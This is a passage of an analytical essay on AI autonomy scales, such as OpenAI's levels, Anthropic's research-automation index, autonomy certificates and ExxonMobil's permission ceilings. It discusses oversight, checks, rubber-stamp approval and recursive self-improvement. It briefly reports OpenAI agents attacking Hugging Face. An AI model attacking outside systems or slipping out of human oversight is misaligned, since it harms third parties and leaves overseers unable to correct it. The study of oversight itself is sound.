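As an alternative to the single number, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose an agentic profile, which rates an agent from 0 to 5 on each of autonomy, efficacy (its power to change its surroundings), goal complexity and generality. Goal complexity runs from one simple aim, through aims that the agent has to split into many subgoals and balance against each other, to goals that it generates without limit. Generality runs from a single task, such as one game, to every cognitive task that people can do.

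| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | A.3 | E.1 | GC.2 | G.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | A.3 | E.3 | GC.4 | G.3 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | A.4 | E.4 | GC.4 | G.2 |

AlphaGo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have the same autonomy rating, but their other ratings show why it would be a mistake for a regulator to look only at autonomy and supervise them in the same way. AlphaGo can affect only a game of Go, and its one aim is to win. Claude with tools can operate a computer, send requests to other companies' software and pursue several objectives at once in different fields.

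Kasirzadeh and Gabriel connect each rating to a kind of safeguard. An agent confined to a simulation may need only basic controls, while one that acts on the physical world needs thorough safety measures. If an agent has a simple goal, testers can compare its output with its instructions. If the goal is complex, people may be unable to judge the result directly and may need new oversight methods or tools for examining the model's internal reasoning. Sector rules can cover a narrow agent, but a general one may cause problems in several sectors at once.

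A profile describes an agent in a particular setting, so the same model can have very different profiles. Without its tools, Claude would probably have an efficacy rating close to the E.2 that Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave ChatGPT-3.5, which could influence the world only through the people who read its answers. The ratings are still coarse. AlphaGo and Claude are both rated A.3, although AlphaGo needs people to start and end its games and Claude can carry out long sequences of actions alone.

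Each of the four dimensions is still a ladder with levels that run from less to more, but together they don't rank every pair of agents. The Waymo car has higher autonomy and efficacy than Claude but lower generality, so neither is further along overall. Claude, however, equals or exceeds AlphaGo on all four dimensions, so those two can still be ranked.

The top level also isn't equally attractive on all four ladders. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that higher efficacy means more potential impact and therefore more risk, so an E.5 rating reads more like a warning than an achievement. A G.5 rating is much more attractive because generality leads towards AGI, and Morris and colleagues call human-level intelligence a "north-star goal for many in our field".

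A system at the top of all four scales would set its own goals, do any cognitive task, fully control its physical surroundings and be able to work without oversight. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel can't be recommending such a system, because they think E.5 systems "warrant the most rigorous oversight". A single autonomy scale can't show this conflict because it doesn't measure what a system can affect.

Profiles have this advantage only if their ratings stay separate. Chojecki rates systems on ten dimensions, more than twice as many as Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, but then multiplies the ratings into one index, which again ranks every system.

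## Autonomy levels as company goals

The claim that levels steer what engineers build is best tested inside the companies where they work. The US armed forces turned the levels of a scale into milestones for their drones, and an AI company could do the same with a scale that tracks its own progress. Two leading developers now have such scales. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, showed its staff a five-level scale in 2024. Anthropic, which makes Claude, began publishing a measure in September 2026 of how much of its own research Claude does.

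### OpenAI's five levels

Bloomberg broke the story on 11 July 2024. It reproduced an OpenAI document with five definitions, which Axios' *OpenAI nears "reasoning"-capable AI* lists:

| Level | OpenAI's definition | What the definition ranks |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chatbots | AI with conversational language | Capability |
| 2. Reasoners | Human-level problem-solving | Capability |
| 3. Agents | Systems that can take actions | Power to act, with or without approval |
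| 4. Innovators | AI that can aid in invention | Capability, with people apparently still involved |
| 5. Organizations | AI that can do the work of an organization | Capability, with autonomy implied |

An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had shared the tiers at an all-hands meeting, and that they ran from today's chatbots to AI that can do an entire organisation's work (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*). Bloomberg's source, whom The Decoder describes as familiar with the matter, said managers told staff that OpenAI was at Level 1 and close to Level 2, where a system solves basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate and no tools.

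Most of the definitions rank capability. An agent that asks permission before every action would still qualify for Level 3, because it can "take actions". Axios says that neither OpenAI's levels nor Google DeepMind's refer to AI becoming autonomous. That is a fair reading of OpenAI's wording but wrong about Google DeepMind, whose "Levels of AGI" paper has a separate autonomy scale.

Level 5 is harder to classify. An organisation's work includes setting goals, dividing up money and checking results, which are also the main ways people supervise a machine. A system that did all of this would leave people with little to do. A human board could still approve its decisions, so the definition suggests full autonomy but doesn't strictly require it.

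The order of the levels is also odd. Each of SAE's driving levels adds a task to the one below, but here a program might reach Level 4 (helping with inventions) without passing Level 3 (taking actions). For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins can help with an invention without taking any action.

The criticism that a scheme can present its top level as a goal gets more support from how OpenAI used its scale than from the scale's wording. SAE denies that its level numbers indicate merit or order of deployment, but OpenAI's managers used theirs to tell employees how far the company had come, which makes Level 5 the company's destination. This doesn't show that any team at OpenAI changed its plans because of the scale.

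### An older goal

OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and the company promises in the charter to try to build AGI directly. Autonomy is therefore part of the goal, and a system that outperformed people at most jobs but waited for approval at every step might not count as AGI.

The charter dates from 2018, six years before OpenAI's levels, so those levels can't have given the company its interest in autonomous systems. SAE's driving levels were already four years old by then, and critics could argue that they influenced OpenAI. But Stayton and Stilgoe think people believed in progress towards machines without humans before SAE published its levels, so OpenAI could have picked up that belief without them.

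OpenAI hasn't kept to one definition of AGI either. *Our vision for the future of AGI* defines it as systems "generally smarter than humans", without mentioning autonomy, and OpenAI writes elsewhere that powerful systems must remain "subject to human control". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the principles OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published that spring put less emphasis on AGI.

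For some years the definition of AGI also had financial consequences. Goldman quotes OpenAI's rules as they stood in 2024, under which its board decided when the company had attained AGI and Microsoft's licences covered only pre-AGI technology. A contract term like that gives managers a stronger reason to care about a definition than a list shown at a staff meeting does.

### From intern to researcher

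In October 2025 Altman set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI research assistant at the level of an intern and March 2028 for a more capable AI researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, said that the company had reached the first goal by its own measurements. It uses "intern" to mean a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research jobs, some of which would take a skilled person several days. The more capable researcher, still due by March 2028, would advance AI research "under human supervision".

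These job titles work as unnumbered levels, since people expect interns to become researchers. The change from "direction" to "supervision" also suggests that people will do less. In Feng and colleagues' terms, the user would move from collaborator or consultant towards approver. The announcement sets a target date for a system that needs less human guidance, so it is better evidence of a company pursuing autonomy than the 2024 list, although it doesn't use the five levels.

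OpenAI reports that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work, and that the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at customer prices. But over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

OpenAI is less sure about the end of the path, which it calls recursive self-improvement (RSI), where AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help. It writes that it doesn't yet know how to get safely to "aligned, full RSI" and that rapid RSI isn't necessarily something to pursue, but it also calls progress towards aligned RSI important for its mission. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) suspects that RSI is "their new AGI". Like Mitchell and colleagues, OpenAI has in effect kept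 the top level as a reference point while reserving judgement on whether to reach it, but OpenAI is also moving up the levels.

### Anthropic's index

Anthropic's measure uses a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) breaks AI research into more than sixty tasks, named after a US government database of jobs, and rates how far AI automates each one:

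- **0:** AI adds nothing.
- **1:** AI is occasionally convenient, for example for looking something up.
- **2:** AI assists, while a person drives and reviews everything.
- **3:** AI collaborates, doing large parts of the task under close direction.
- **4:** AI leads, completing most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves.
- **5:** AI is autonomous, with little or no human involvement.

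According to Globaia, which charts AI progress, Anthropic applied the scale to 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate the work each month. The share of work that Claude led rose each month, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or 4, and none was at level 5.

Claude's ratings matched those of Anthropic's staff exactly 59% of the time and were within one level 97% of the time. Two staff members rating the same task agreed exactly only 35% of the time. The boundaries between levels are unclear even to people who do the work, so the increase from 22% to 26% may not mean much. The rise from 1% to 26% is harder to explain by rating errors.

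The index records how people and Claude actually share the work. As on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale, this means that dropping an approval step can raise a rating, but better tools for checking the output can't. A manager who wanted a higher rating would have a reason to drop approvals.

Anthropic presents the index as information for the public, governments and outside researchers, and a company can publish a number without wanting it to rise. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the oversight that Anthropic reported alongside the index. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any moment on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Software checked every action before the agent carried it out, and a separate system reviewed the records afterwards and sent about 50 of the most serious cases a week to people. With so many agents, "a person supervises" can mean that software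 does most of the supervising.

### The same milestone as target and alarm

Anthropic's safety policy treats AI's growing role in research as a danger sign. Third-party notes titled *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* refer to the policy's "Autonomy Threat Model 2", which despite its name is about speed, specifically whether AI development is accelerating in a way that could indicate a dangerous feedback loop.

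Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 described a significant speedup in research from AI that had not yet reached a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, read the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR's researchers agree that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but think those models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

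METR published a second study the same day. According to Globaia's summary, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast, and that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speedup. AI still couldn't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself. This is a judgement about one company that outsiders can't easily check. METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative.

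The speedup came mainly from AI helping researchers, well before AI reached the top of Epoch's scale. In May, reviewing an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) had objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation. A warning triggered only at the top level would have come too late. Canellas and Haga similarly worry about the middle levels of car automation, while public attention goes to the last level.

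OpenAI wants an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, used METR's findings in its own model on 10 November. All six authors now expect an AI researcher at least as good as the best human ones during 2027, if nobody deliberately slows down. Globaia reports that they consider this prospect a reason to pause or substantially slow development.

The companies' leaders are divided in a similar way. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI published its figures on faster research on the same weekend that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that Anthropic wants the world to have the option of a verifiable pause.

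A threshold that serves as an alarm restrains a company only if the company loses something by crossing it. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted many of METR's conclusions and promised a report on where the company stands against its policy. Anthropic's actions after that report will be better evidence of how it uses the threshold than the policy's wording.

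### Tests that reward finishing alone

Benchmarks may influence developers more than autonomy levels do. METR's best-known test gives agents software tasks and reports the length of task they can complete with a 50% success rate. Length is the time a skilled person needs, which METR measured by hiring programmers, according to Understanding AI. The programmers took about eight hours on one task, speeding up a financial program by rewriting part of it for graphics chips. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, managed tasks of about two seconds, and GPT-5 managed tasks of around three hours.

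The agent has to finish without help, and this affects which agents score well. Suppose agent A completes 60 of 100 tasks alone and gets the rest wrong. Agent B completes 50 alone and stops to ask one question on another 45, which it would complete if someone answered. A wins by 60 to 50 when nobody answers, but B would win by 95 to 60 if each task allowed one answer. A developer who trains for the score without help has a reason to make B guess instead of asking, even though most employers would rather have an assistant that asks.

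Evaluators have good reason to test agents without helping them. Help makes it hard to tell how much of the success belongs to the agent, and someone worried about an agent escaping control needs to know what it can do alone. But it is a problem when people treat the result as a general measure of progress. Globaia's chart of METR's results is titled "Autonomy Horizon", although the test measures only what agents can do without help. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes METR as finding that a Claude model "could work for" at least 16 hours, but 16 hours is how long the tasks take a person, and the model may have needed much less time.

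The test has no numbered levels, so any pressure it creates for AI to work alone would remain even if every levels scheme were dropped. As one alternative, OpenAI counts a task as a success in its internal figures even if a researcher stepped in, and reports separately how often that happened. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) warn in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that benchmarks may not reflect how much research companies automate. They propose other measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital instead of labour and whether people's ability to oversee the research keeps up.

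### Demand without a scheme

OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what its agents wrote. Epoch AI likewise still rates choosing what to work on, deciding what to release and dividing up computing power at level 1. This could mean that companies want people to keep these decisions, or only that AI isn't yet good at them, and the ratings would be the same in either case.

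Pauses are better evidence of choice, because a company that pauses is holding back something it could do. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped one kind of training for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. In August it restricted work on its Astra model because the model might have critical hacking abilities. The following week, researchers' use of computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, but shifts to other models made up for about 85% of the drop. OpenAI did slow one model down for safety, but its researchers' demand for computing power hardly changed, and that demand can be explained without autonomy levels.

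Customer demand is another explanation, since it would lead any company to build more capable agents. Todd (2026) calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of eightfold a year when he wrote. Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, spend an average of 20 hours a week with it.

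However, demand for agents isn't necessarily demand for unsupervised agents. Anthropic's usage study covers interactive sessions, where a person works with the agent. Customer demand therefore more easily explains why companies build better agents than why they try to remove people. Employers' wish to save on salaries, which Bradshaw and colleagues blamed in 2013, is a more likely reason for removing people. Competition may matter more for research agents, since a company that automates its own research gets its next model sooner. Ghaffary notes in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that some firms see self-improving AI as the future of the field.

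### How to tell the two apart

Internal documents would be the most direct evidence of whether the scale influenced OpenAI's teams. It did if they began to budget, hire or set deadlines by level after July 2024. If their plans did not change, the scale was probably a way of describing decisions they had already made.

Outsiders could judge whether a company is following an autonomy scheme or customer demand by looking at products where the two favor different choices. Better tools for reviewing an agent's work might sell well without changing its autonomy level, while removing an approval step would raise the level even if customers turned the step back on. A company following the scheme would neglect the review tools and keep removing approvals that customers want, whereas one following demand would invest in the tools.

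Comparing companies with and without a scale is less promising, because they compete for the same customers and hire each other's staff, and a company that already cares about autonomy is more likely to adopt a scale. An experiment would avoid these problems. Researchers could give product managers the same budget and sales figures, show half of them a numbered scale, and compare which features each group chose to fund. A difference would show that a scale can influence such decisions, though not that one did so at OpenAI.

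Progress on any of this depends on what companies disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on automated AI research as depending almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases. An evaluator with the access METR had at Anthropic could ask to see planning documents as well as benchmark scores, but the company might redact those documents too.

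## The reply that autonomy can be chosen for each deployment

Defenders of autonomy levels also reply that people can choose how much autonomy an agent has in each deployment. This could be true even if some schemes rank full autonomy as best and some companies pursue it. Feng and colleagues make the fullest case for this reply. It would fail if nobody could measure the chosen autonomy separately from capability, or if competition, cost and product defaults left people little choice.

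### One agent in five user roles

Feng and colleagues put one imaginary agent through all five levels with the same question about generative AI and the US economy. It can browse the web, run code and write documents on a computer that it shares with its user, and only the user's role changes:

- At Level 1 the user is an operator, who plans the research. The agent follows along, suggests search queries, summarises reports on request and completes lines of code.
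- At Level 2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, the user edits it and divides up the work, and the two proceed side by side. The user can take over the agent's part at any moment, for example if it starts inventing references.
- At Level 3 the user is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, but it asks which studies deserve a closer look and whether its references are reliable. The user can pause it and request changes but can't take control.
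- At Level 4 the user is an approver. The agent displays its plan without inviting comments, and it comes back only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants approval for a consequential action.
- At Level 5 the user is an observer, and the agent delivers a finished report with its own code and charts.

The user loses more control in the step from consultant to approver than the names suggest. Before writing a report, a Level 3 agent might ask what the user wants from it, while a Level 4 agent might settle on a casual document in bullet points and ask for a yes or no. The user can reject that format, but the agent has decided what to ask.

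These sketches show that one agent could work in five different ways, but not how well each would work, because Feng and colleagues didn't build the five versions and compare the reports.

They do see good uses for the lower levels. The operator level suits high-stakes expert work, where a mistake would be expensive or the law requires someone to answer for the decision. Operators and collaborators also learn by doing, as language students do when they practise instead of having an agent translate. Collaboration helps when an agent can't reliably do part of the job, and approval suits work with so many minor decisions that making them all would wear out the user. Some of these reasons will weaken as agents improve, since a reliable agent needs less checking. But students will still need to practise to learn a language, and courts will still need a person to hold responsible.

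Feng and colleagues see a case for Level 5 only in closed environments and in work where a developer can show that users make the result worse, perhaps because the information is too complex for them to follow. More tasks will meet the second condition as agents improve, so here capability does affect the choice of level. But that condition concerns only the quality of the result, and a user who makes a report slightly worse may still need to understand it.

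Lower levels also take work to build. In Feng and colleagues' list of essential controls, a Level 5 agent needs only an emergency switch. A Level 2 agent needs a way to pass control back and forth and a shared view of progress, and a Level 3 agent needs an interface that helps it get useful advice from its user. A company that has built only a Level 5 agent can't offer the lower levels by changing a setting.

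### Certificates that set a limit

Other people have little reason to rely on a developer's choice of autonomy level if the developer can quietly reverse it. Feng and colleagues therefore propose autonomy certificates, digital documents that state the highest level at which an agent can operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. A government body, a nonprofit or a company could issue them. The developer would give the issuer a private copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The issuer would run its own tests before granting the certificate.

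A certificate would cover only the agent that the issuer tested. If the developer added a tool that can alter a database, for example, the agent would face new situations where it should ask permission, and the developer would have to renew the certificate. Renewal could be faster for minor changes.

Certificates would also help developers choose a workable mix of agents when they combine several. A team of only Level 1 agents would keep waiting for instructions, while a team of only Level 5 agents might hardly communicate and would be hard to steer or audit.

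This is probably the best answer any of these schemes offers to the criticism that levels steer developers towards the top. On a certificate, the level is a limit, and a higher level means a weaker guarantee for outsiders. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's in-house agents by risk, uses the five levels similarly and calls for stricter controls at the higher ones.

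However, a Level 4 certificate wouldn't guarantee that a person approves anything, because Feng and colleagues count another AI agent as a possible user. Certificates meant to protect human oversight would have to require a human approver.

### Does the test measure autonomy or ability?

An issuer must be able to measure an agent's level. Feng and colleagues argue that benchmark scores aren't enough for this, and that the agent's code reveals too little about how it interacts with its user. Their assisted evaluation therefore tests the agent first without a user, then with more help in each round until it reaches a pass mark. In the second round, the user only approves or rejects actions, as at Level 4. The agent's level depends on how much help it needed to pass.

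Feng and colleagues first say that the test should measure how much involvement an agent requests, and then that it finds the minimum involvement the agent needs in order to pass. These amounts can differ, because an agent can request approval that it doesn't need if its developer told it to, and it can need help that it never requests.

Suppose an agent completes 70% of its tasks alone, 85% when a user approves or rejects its actions, and 95% when a user also gives advice. With the same design, it is a Level 5 agent if the pass mark is 65%, Level 4 if it is 80%, and Level 3 if it is 90%. If the developer then installs a better model that completes 92% of tasks alone, the agent is Level 5 at all three pass marks. Its rating rises at the two higher pass marks because it has become more capable, as it would on a capability scale.

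On a more charitable reading, the testers leave the agent's approval steps switched on. An agent that has to wait for approval in the middle of a task will then stall and fail the first round, move to the second, and get the Level 4 rating that fits its design. But Feng and colleagues describe the first round as a test of "fully autonomous capabilities", which suggests that the agent should try to finish alone. The charitable reading also doesn't help if the approval comes after the part of the job that the testers score, as it does when a coding agent finishes a repair and then waits for approval to merge it.

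The opposite error is more dangerous. A developer could let a poor agent run unattended, without instructing it to consult anyone. In the test, the agent would fail the early rounds and pass only with a consultant's help, so it would be rated Level 3. In use it would have no consultant, and a Level 3 certificate would badly understate how freely it acts.

Other researchers equate autonomy with ability more openly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) defines an agent's autonomy level as the hardest grade of task it can finish without help at a set success rate. The scoring guide in *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026) is fairer because it doesn't penalise an agent for asking about something only the user knows. But it lowers the score when users have to steer the agent repeatedly, so a high autonomy score still depends partly on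 being good at the job.

Ability doesn't have to come into it. Lassiter and Bent reproduce four levels from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that say only who has to act. At the lowest level, the system recommends and a person decides whether to act. At the next, it acts if a person approves, then it acts unless a person stops it, and at the highest it acts without anyone. *Molecular LLM Agents* (2026), on AI agents for chemistry, proposes a simple ratio:

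R = (mandatory human checks) / (consequential decisions)

If an agent makes 20 consequential decisions in an experiment and has to stop for a person at five of them, R is 0.25. Switching to a better model doesn't change R unless someone also removes a check. R is much closer to what Feng and colleagues mean by autonomy, although someone still has to decide which decisions are consequential.

The ratio counts a check even if the person approves everything without looking. According to *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026), an agent supervised this way is working at a higher level than the one it is set to. An issuer should ask for evidence such as how long approvals take, how often reviewers reject proposals, and whether they notice deliberately planted errors. An issuer could also run the agent with no one in the user's role and check that it stops wherever it is supposed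 to.

### ExxonMobil's ceiling

ExxonMobil, whose separate scales for capability and permission avoid much of this confusion, had already been reviewing AI projects for two years, with risk questionnaires and trained advisers, when Zheng and colleagues added levels for agents. They compare an agent to an employee who knows how to do a job but still needs a manager's approval. An agent's capability level, C1 to C5, determines the highest permission level, A1 to A5, that it can have:

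| Capability | Comparable role | Highest permission | What people do at that permission level |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: perceives, or reasons simply, when called | Tool | A1, "hands on" | Start each task and correct mistakes |
| C2: reasons well enough to help with decisions | Adviser | A2, "instructions on" | Decide, and carry out every action |
| C3: plans and uses tools for a defined task | Junior operator | A3, "eyes on" | Supervise, and approve or undo actions |
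| C4: plans and completes open-ended work from a goal | Senior operator | A4, "mind on" | Set goals and limits, and handle exceptions |
| C5: runs, monitors and adapts a whole operation | Plant manager | A5, "mind off" | Set policies beforehand |

Reviewers first rate the capability of the whole system, which may be higher than that of any agent inside it. They then weigh the possible damage, whether people could reverse it, who would be accountable and what safeguards exist, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, where the process ends, the team has to redesign the application. Zheng and colleagues expect most agents to work at A1 to A3.

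Their main example is a system that finds and repairs gaps in the company's data, including live readings from drilling sensors. When someone makes a request, a supervising agent passes the work to specialist agents, which locate a gap, search the logs for its cause and start a job to fill it. Each specialist is C3, but together they pursue a goal through several steps, so the system is C4. It falls short of C5 because it doesn't continuously monitor and adapt itself.

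ExxonMobil runs the system at A3, one level below its ceiling, and a person approves consequential actions. A badly chosen repair job could corrupt other systems that use the data, introduce errors that nobody notices or waste a lot of computing power. The company is comfortable with A3 because staff can check the results against reliable records and reverse the repairs. That reasoning is in some tension with the risk of unnoticed errors, since people can only reverse an error they have noticed. Zheng and colleagues also consider A2 workable, where the system recommends repairs and people make them.

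A second system helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year on oil and gas wells. It is C3, but the company keeps it at A2, so it only gives advice. Nobody can check many of its conclusions against an independent record, and engineers can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well. Interpreting the reports correctly also often depends on experience that they don't contain.

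In these cases, a company gave agents less autonomy than they were capable of for reasons specific to each job, as defenders of levels say is possible. But the accounts come from the company's own staff, who don't report how many errors the limits prevented or how much time they added.

Zheng and colleagues still let capability limit how much autonomy a system can have, whereas Feng and colleagues think a fairly weak agent can safely work alone on simple, well-defined tasks. The limit is a problem for an airbag controller, which senses a crash and makes a simple decision. That sounds like C1, so the framework would require a person to start it each time. A system's autonomy should depend on whether it is good enough at its particular job, and a general capability rating is a rough guide to that.

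The maximum level also rises with each better model, and in both examples the permission level is one below it. If a company always kept that gap, permission would rise with capability while always looking cautious. Zheng and colleagues say that the gap needn't be one level and that an organisation can return from A3 to A2. Still, they write about building confidence in order to "advance", and they designed the oil-field system so that parts of it could move towards A3.

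### Two scales for regulated work

Even when permission has its own scale, people still have to choose a suitable level. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) considers this problem in government offices and other regulated settings. It keeps Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy and adds five levels of agency, meaning what a system can perceive and affect. At the lowest level of agency, a system only works on text that someone gives it. At the third, it can read outside sources but change nothing. At the fourth, it can make changes that are easy to undo, and at the fifth, it can make payments or submit final records.

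They state that "lower autonomy is not a deficiency", because offices often need checkpoints to show who decided what. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and data-protection regulation also reserve some decisions for people and restrict which data an agent can use. The two scales are separate but affect each other. The more an agent does alone, the fewer chances people have to correct it, so its designers should limit the damage it can do.

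This makes two different designs sensible. In one, an agent can update official records, but an official triggers every step. In the other, an agent scans new legislation all day without supervision and posts summaries, but can't change any record. The second agent ranks far above the first on a single autonomy scale, although a mistake by the first could do much more harm.

But adding a scale doesn't remove the pull towards the most autonomy. Safin and Balta call the corner with the most autonomy and agency the "theoretical high-value target", though they accept that technical and legal problems make it the hardest to reach. Their first worked example, which moves towards that corner, is an agent that forwards a public office's incoming letters, emails and receipts to the responsible departments. An expert originally had to approve every item. The designers removed that step once the classification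 was accurate enough, and the agent now consults an expert only when its confidence is low.

That is a reasonable decision for routine post, and people still see the doubtful cases. But the designers gave the agent more autonomy because capability had improved. Safin and Balta expect this to happen more generally. They write that a stronger model may make it safe to drop an approval that a weaker one needed.

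They also count sending these emails as reversible because recipients can catch mistakes. The office can redirect a misplaced letter, but it can't undo the disclosure once the wrong recipient has read someone's personal details.

### Cost, competition and defaults

An organisation may be free in principle to limit an agent's autonomy but find it too expensive to do so. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) makes this objection, noting that effective oversight can be costly and can undermine the main reason for using an agent, which is that it works by itself. If one company checks its agents and a rival doesn't, the rival may deliver sooner and charge less. Enough of this pressure could make every company drop its checks, even if none wanted to.

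But checking everything and checking nothing aren't the only options. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works out the cheapest share of an agent's actions to leave unreviewed. Its result follows from a cost per action of

cost(a) = r(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa),

where a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, r is the cost of reviewing one action, h is the expected harm from an unreviewed action, and β measures how quickly errors spread when later actions build on earlier ones. If h is less than r, the cheapest share is

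a* = (r − h) / (2βh),

as long as this is no more than 1. If r is 1, h is 0.3 and β is 1.5, a* is 0.7 / 0.9, or about 0.78. The company should let most actions through but review roughly a fifth of them, because errors that spread make the last unreviewed actions the most expensive.

The same formula shows how the choice could disappear. If a better model halved the harm to 0.15, a* would be above 1, and reviewing nothing would be cheapest. The company would reach the same answer without a better model if it paid for only half the harm and its customers or strangers bore the rest. But if better tools halved the cost of reviewing, r, while h stayed at 0.3, a* would fall to about 0.22, and the company should review nearly four actions in five.

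In the supply-chain experiment in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026), more autonomy tended to lower costs for the factory and the distributor but raise them for the retailer. A company competing on cost would therefore have a reason to keep some agents under closer control than others. One experiment can't show how common this is, but it is evidence against the idea that competition always favours the top level of autonomy.

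Defaults may limit users more directly than cost does. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) rated 30 widely used agent products on Feng and colleagues' scale. It placed chat assistants that wait for the next message at Levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at Levels 4 and 5. Two of the five browser agents gave users no way to step in while a task was running, so those users could choose whether to start the agent but not how closely to supervise it. Four of the 30 products had no documented way to stop an agent.

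Other defaults favour supervision. Several coding agents ask for approval before editing files or running commands, and some browser agents ask before logging in or paying. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but a customer can set them to start automatically, for example when a record changes, and to work without approval.

Staufer and colleagues based the ratings on public information up to the end of 2025 and didn't test the products. They only included agents that can work with little oversight, so the index doesn't show how common high autonomy is among AI products generally. It does show that the products companies sell often lack the choice in Feng and colleagues' sketches.

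People can also lose the ability to return to a lower level of autonomy. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that long use of AI erodes the skills people need to oversee it and that current agent products make this worse. ExxonMobil could return its data system from A3 to A2 only if its staff still knew how to make the repairs.

### Who makes the choice

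Feng and colleagues mainly give the choice of autonomy level to developers, who decide which controls exist. At Level 4, users can also say beforehand which actions need their approval. Zheng and colleagues give the choice to the organisation that uses the agent, on the principle that it shouldn't allow more autonomy than it is prepared to answer for. Most products split the choice between the developer and that organisation. Staufer and colleagues point out that a company like HubSpot can't foresee every use of its platform, while its customers can't inspect the underlying model, so neither has all the information needed to choose well.

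Within one organisation, the choice may belong to whoever can change the settings. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (2026) describes a prototype that helps dispatchers run a mine. Managers can choose how much autonomy each agent has in each type of situation. The agent can suggest an action, act after approval, or automatically carry out a limited set of reversible actions. Dangerous or irreversible decisions go to a human dispatcher. In the current prototype, however, the same settings keep those decisions with a person, because the separate layer of safety rules is only planned, so someone who changes the wrong setting could remove the safeguard.

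Users often have the least say in how autonomous an AI system is. Someone using a browser agent can only accept the autonomy that its developer built in, and an employee may have to work with settings that a manager chose. Users who do have a choice may not notice that they are making one. ChatGPT can answer a question at Level 1 and act on websites at Level 4 in the same window, and Staufer and colleagues warn that people may not expect a request to have real consequences.

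A regulator can set limits that developers and their customers must follow. It could also make companies pay for harm to outsiders, which would raise h in the cost formula and make reviewing more worthwhile. But a legal right to intervene does little good if nobody can use it in time. According to *Regulating AI Agents*, people may be unable to oversee agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, and off-switches and rollbacks may not work on them.

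Outsiders can't change an agent's settings, even though it may act on their property. Staufer and colleagues report that Amazon threatened legal action against Perplexity because its Comet browser didn't identify itself as an agent on Amazon's site. Feng and colleagues want every agent to carry its certificate, so that other agents and developers can read it. A shop could then refuse any agent certified above a certain level, if agents had to identify themselves.

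## Whether people keep partial autonomy in practice

A company that makes its agent wait for approval has chosen an intermediate level of autonomy, but sceptics argue that it won't keep the agent there. A reliable machine gives its supervisor little to correct, so the supervisor's attention drifts and they start approving requests without reading them. As the machine gets faster, the person becomes the slowest step in the job, and removing the approval step becomes an obvious way to finish sooner. Each of these changes can look reasonable to whoever makes it, so a system could reach full autonomy without anyone having aimed for it.

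If this is right, the level of autonomy chosen for each deployment holds only at first. The organisation might later change the setting, or it might keep the setting while people stop meaningfully supervising the system. Evidence about whether organisations change the setting doesn't settle whether people still supervise the system meaningfully.

### Supervising a machine that seldom fails

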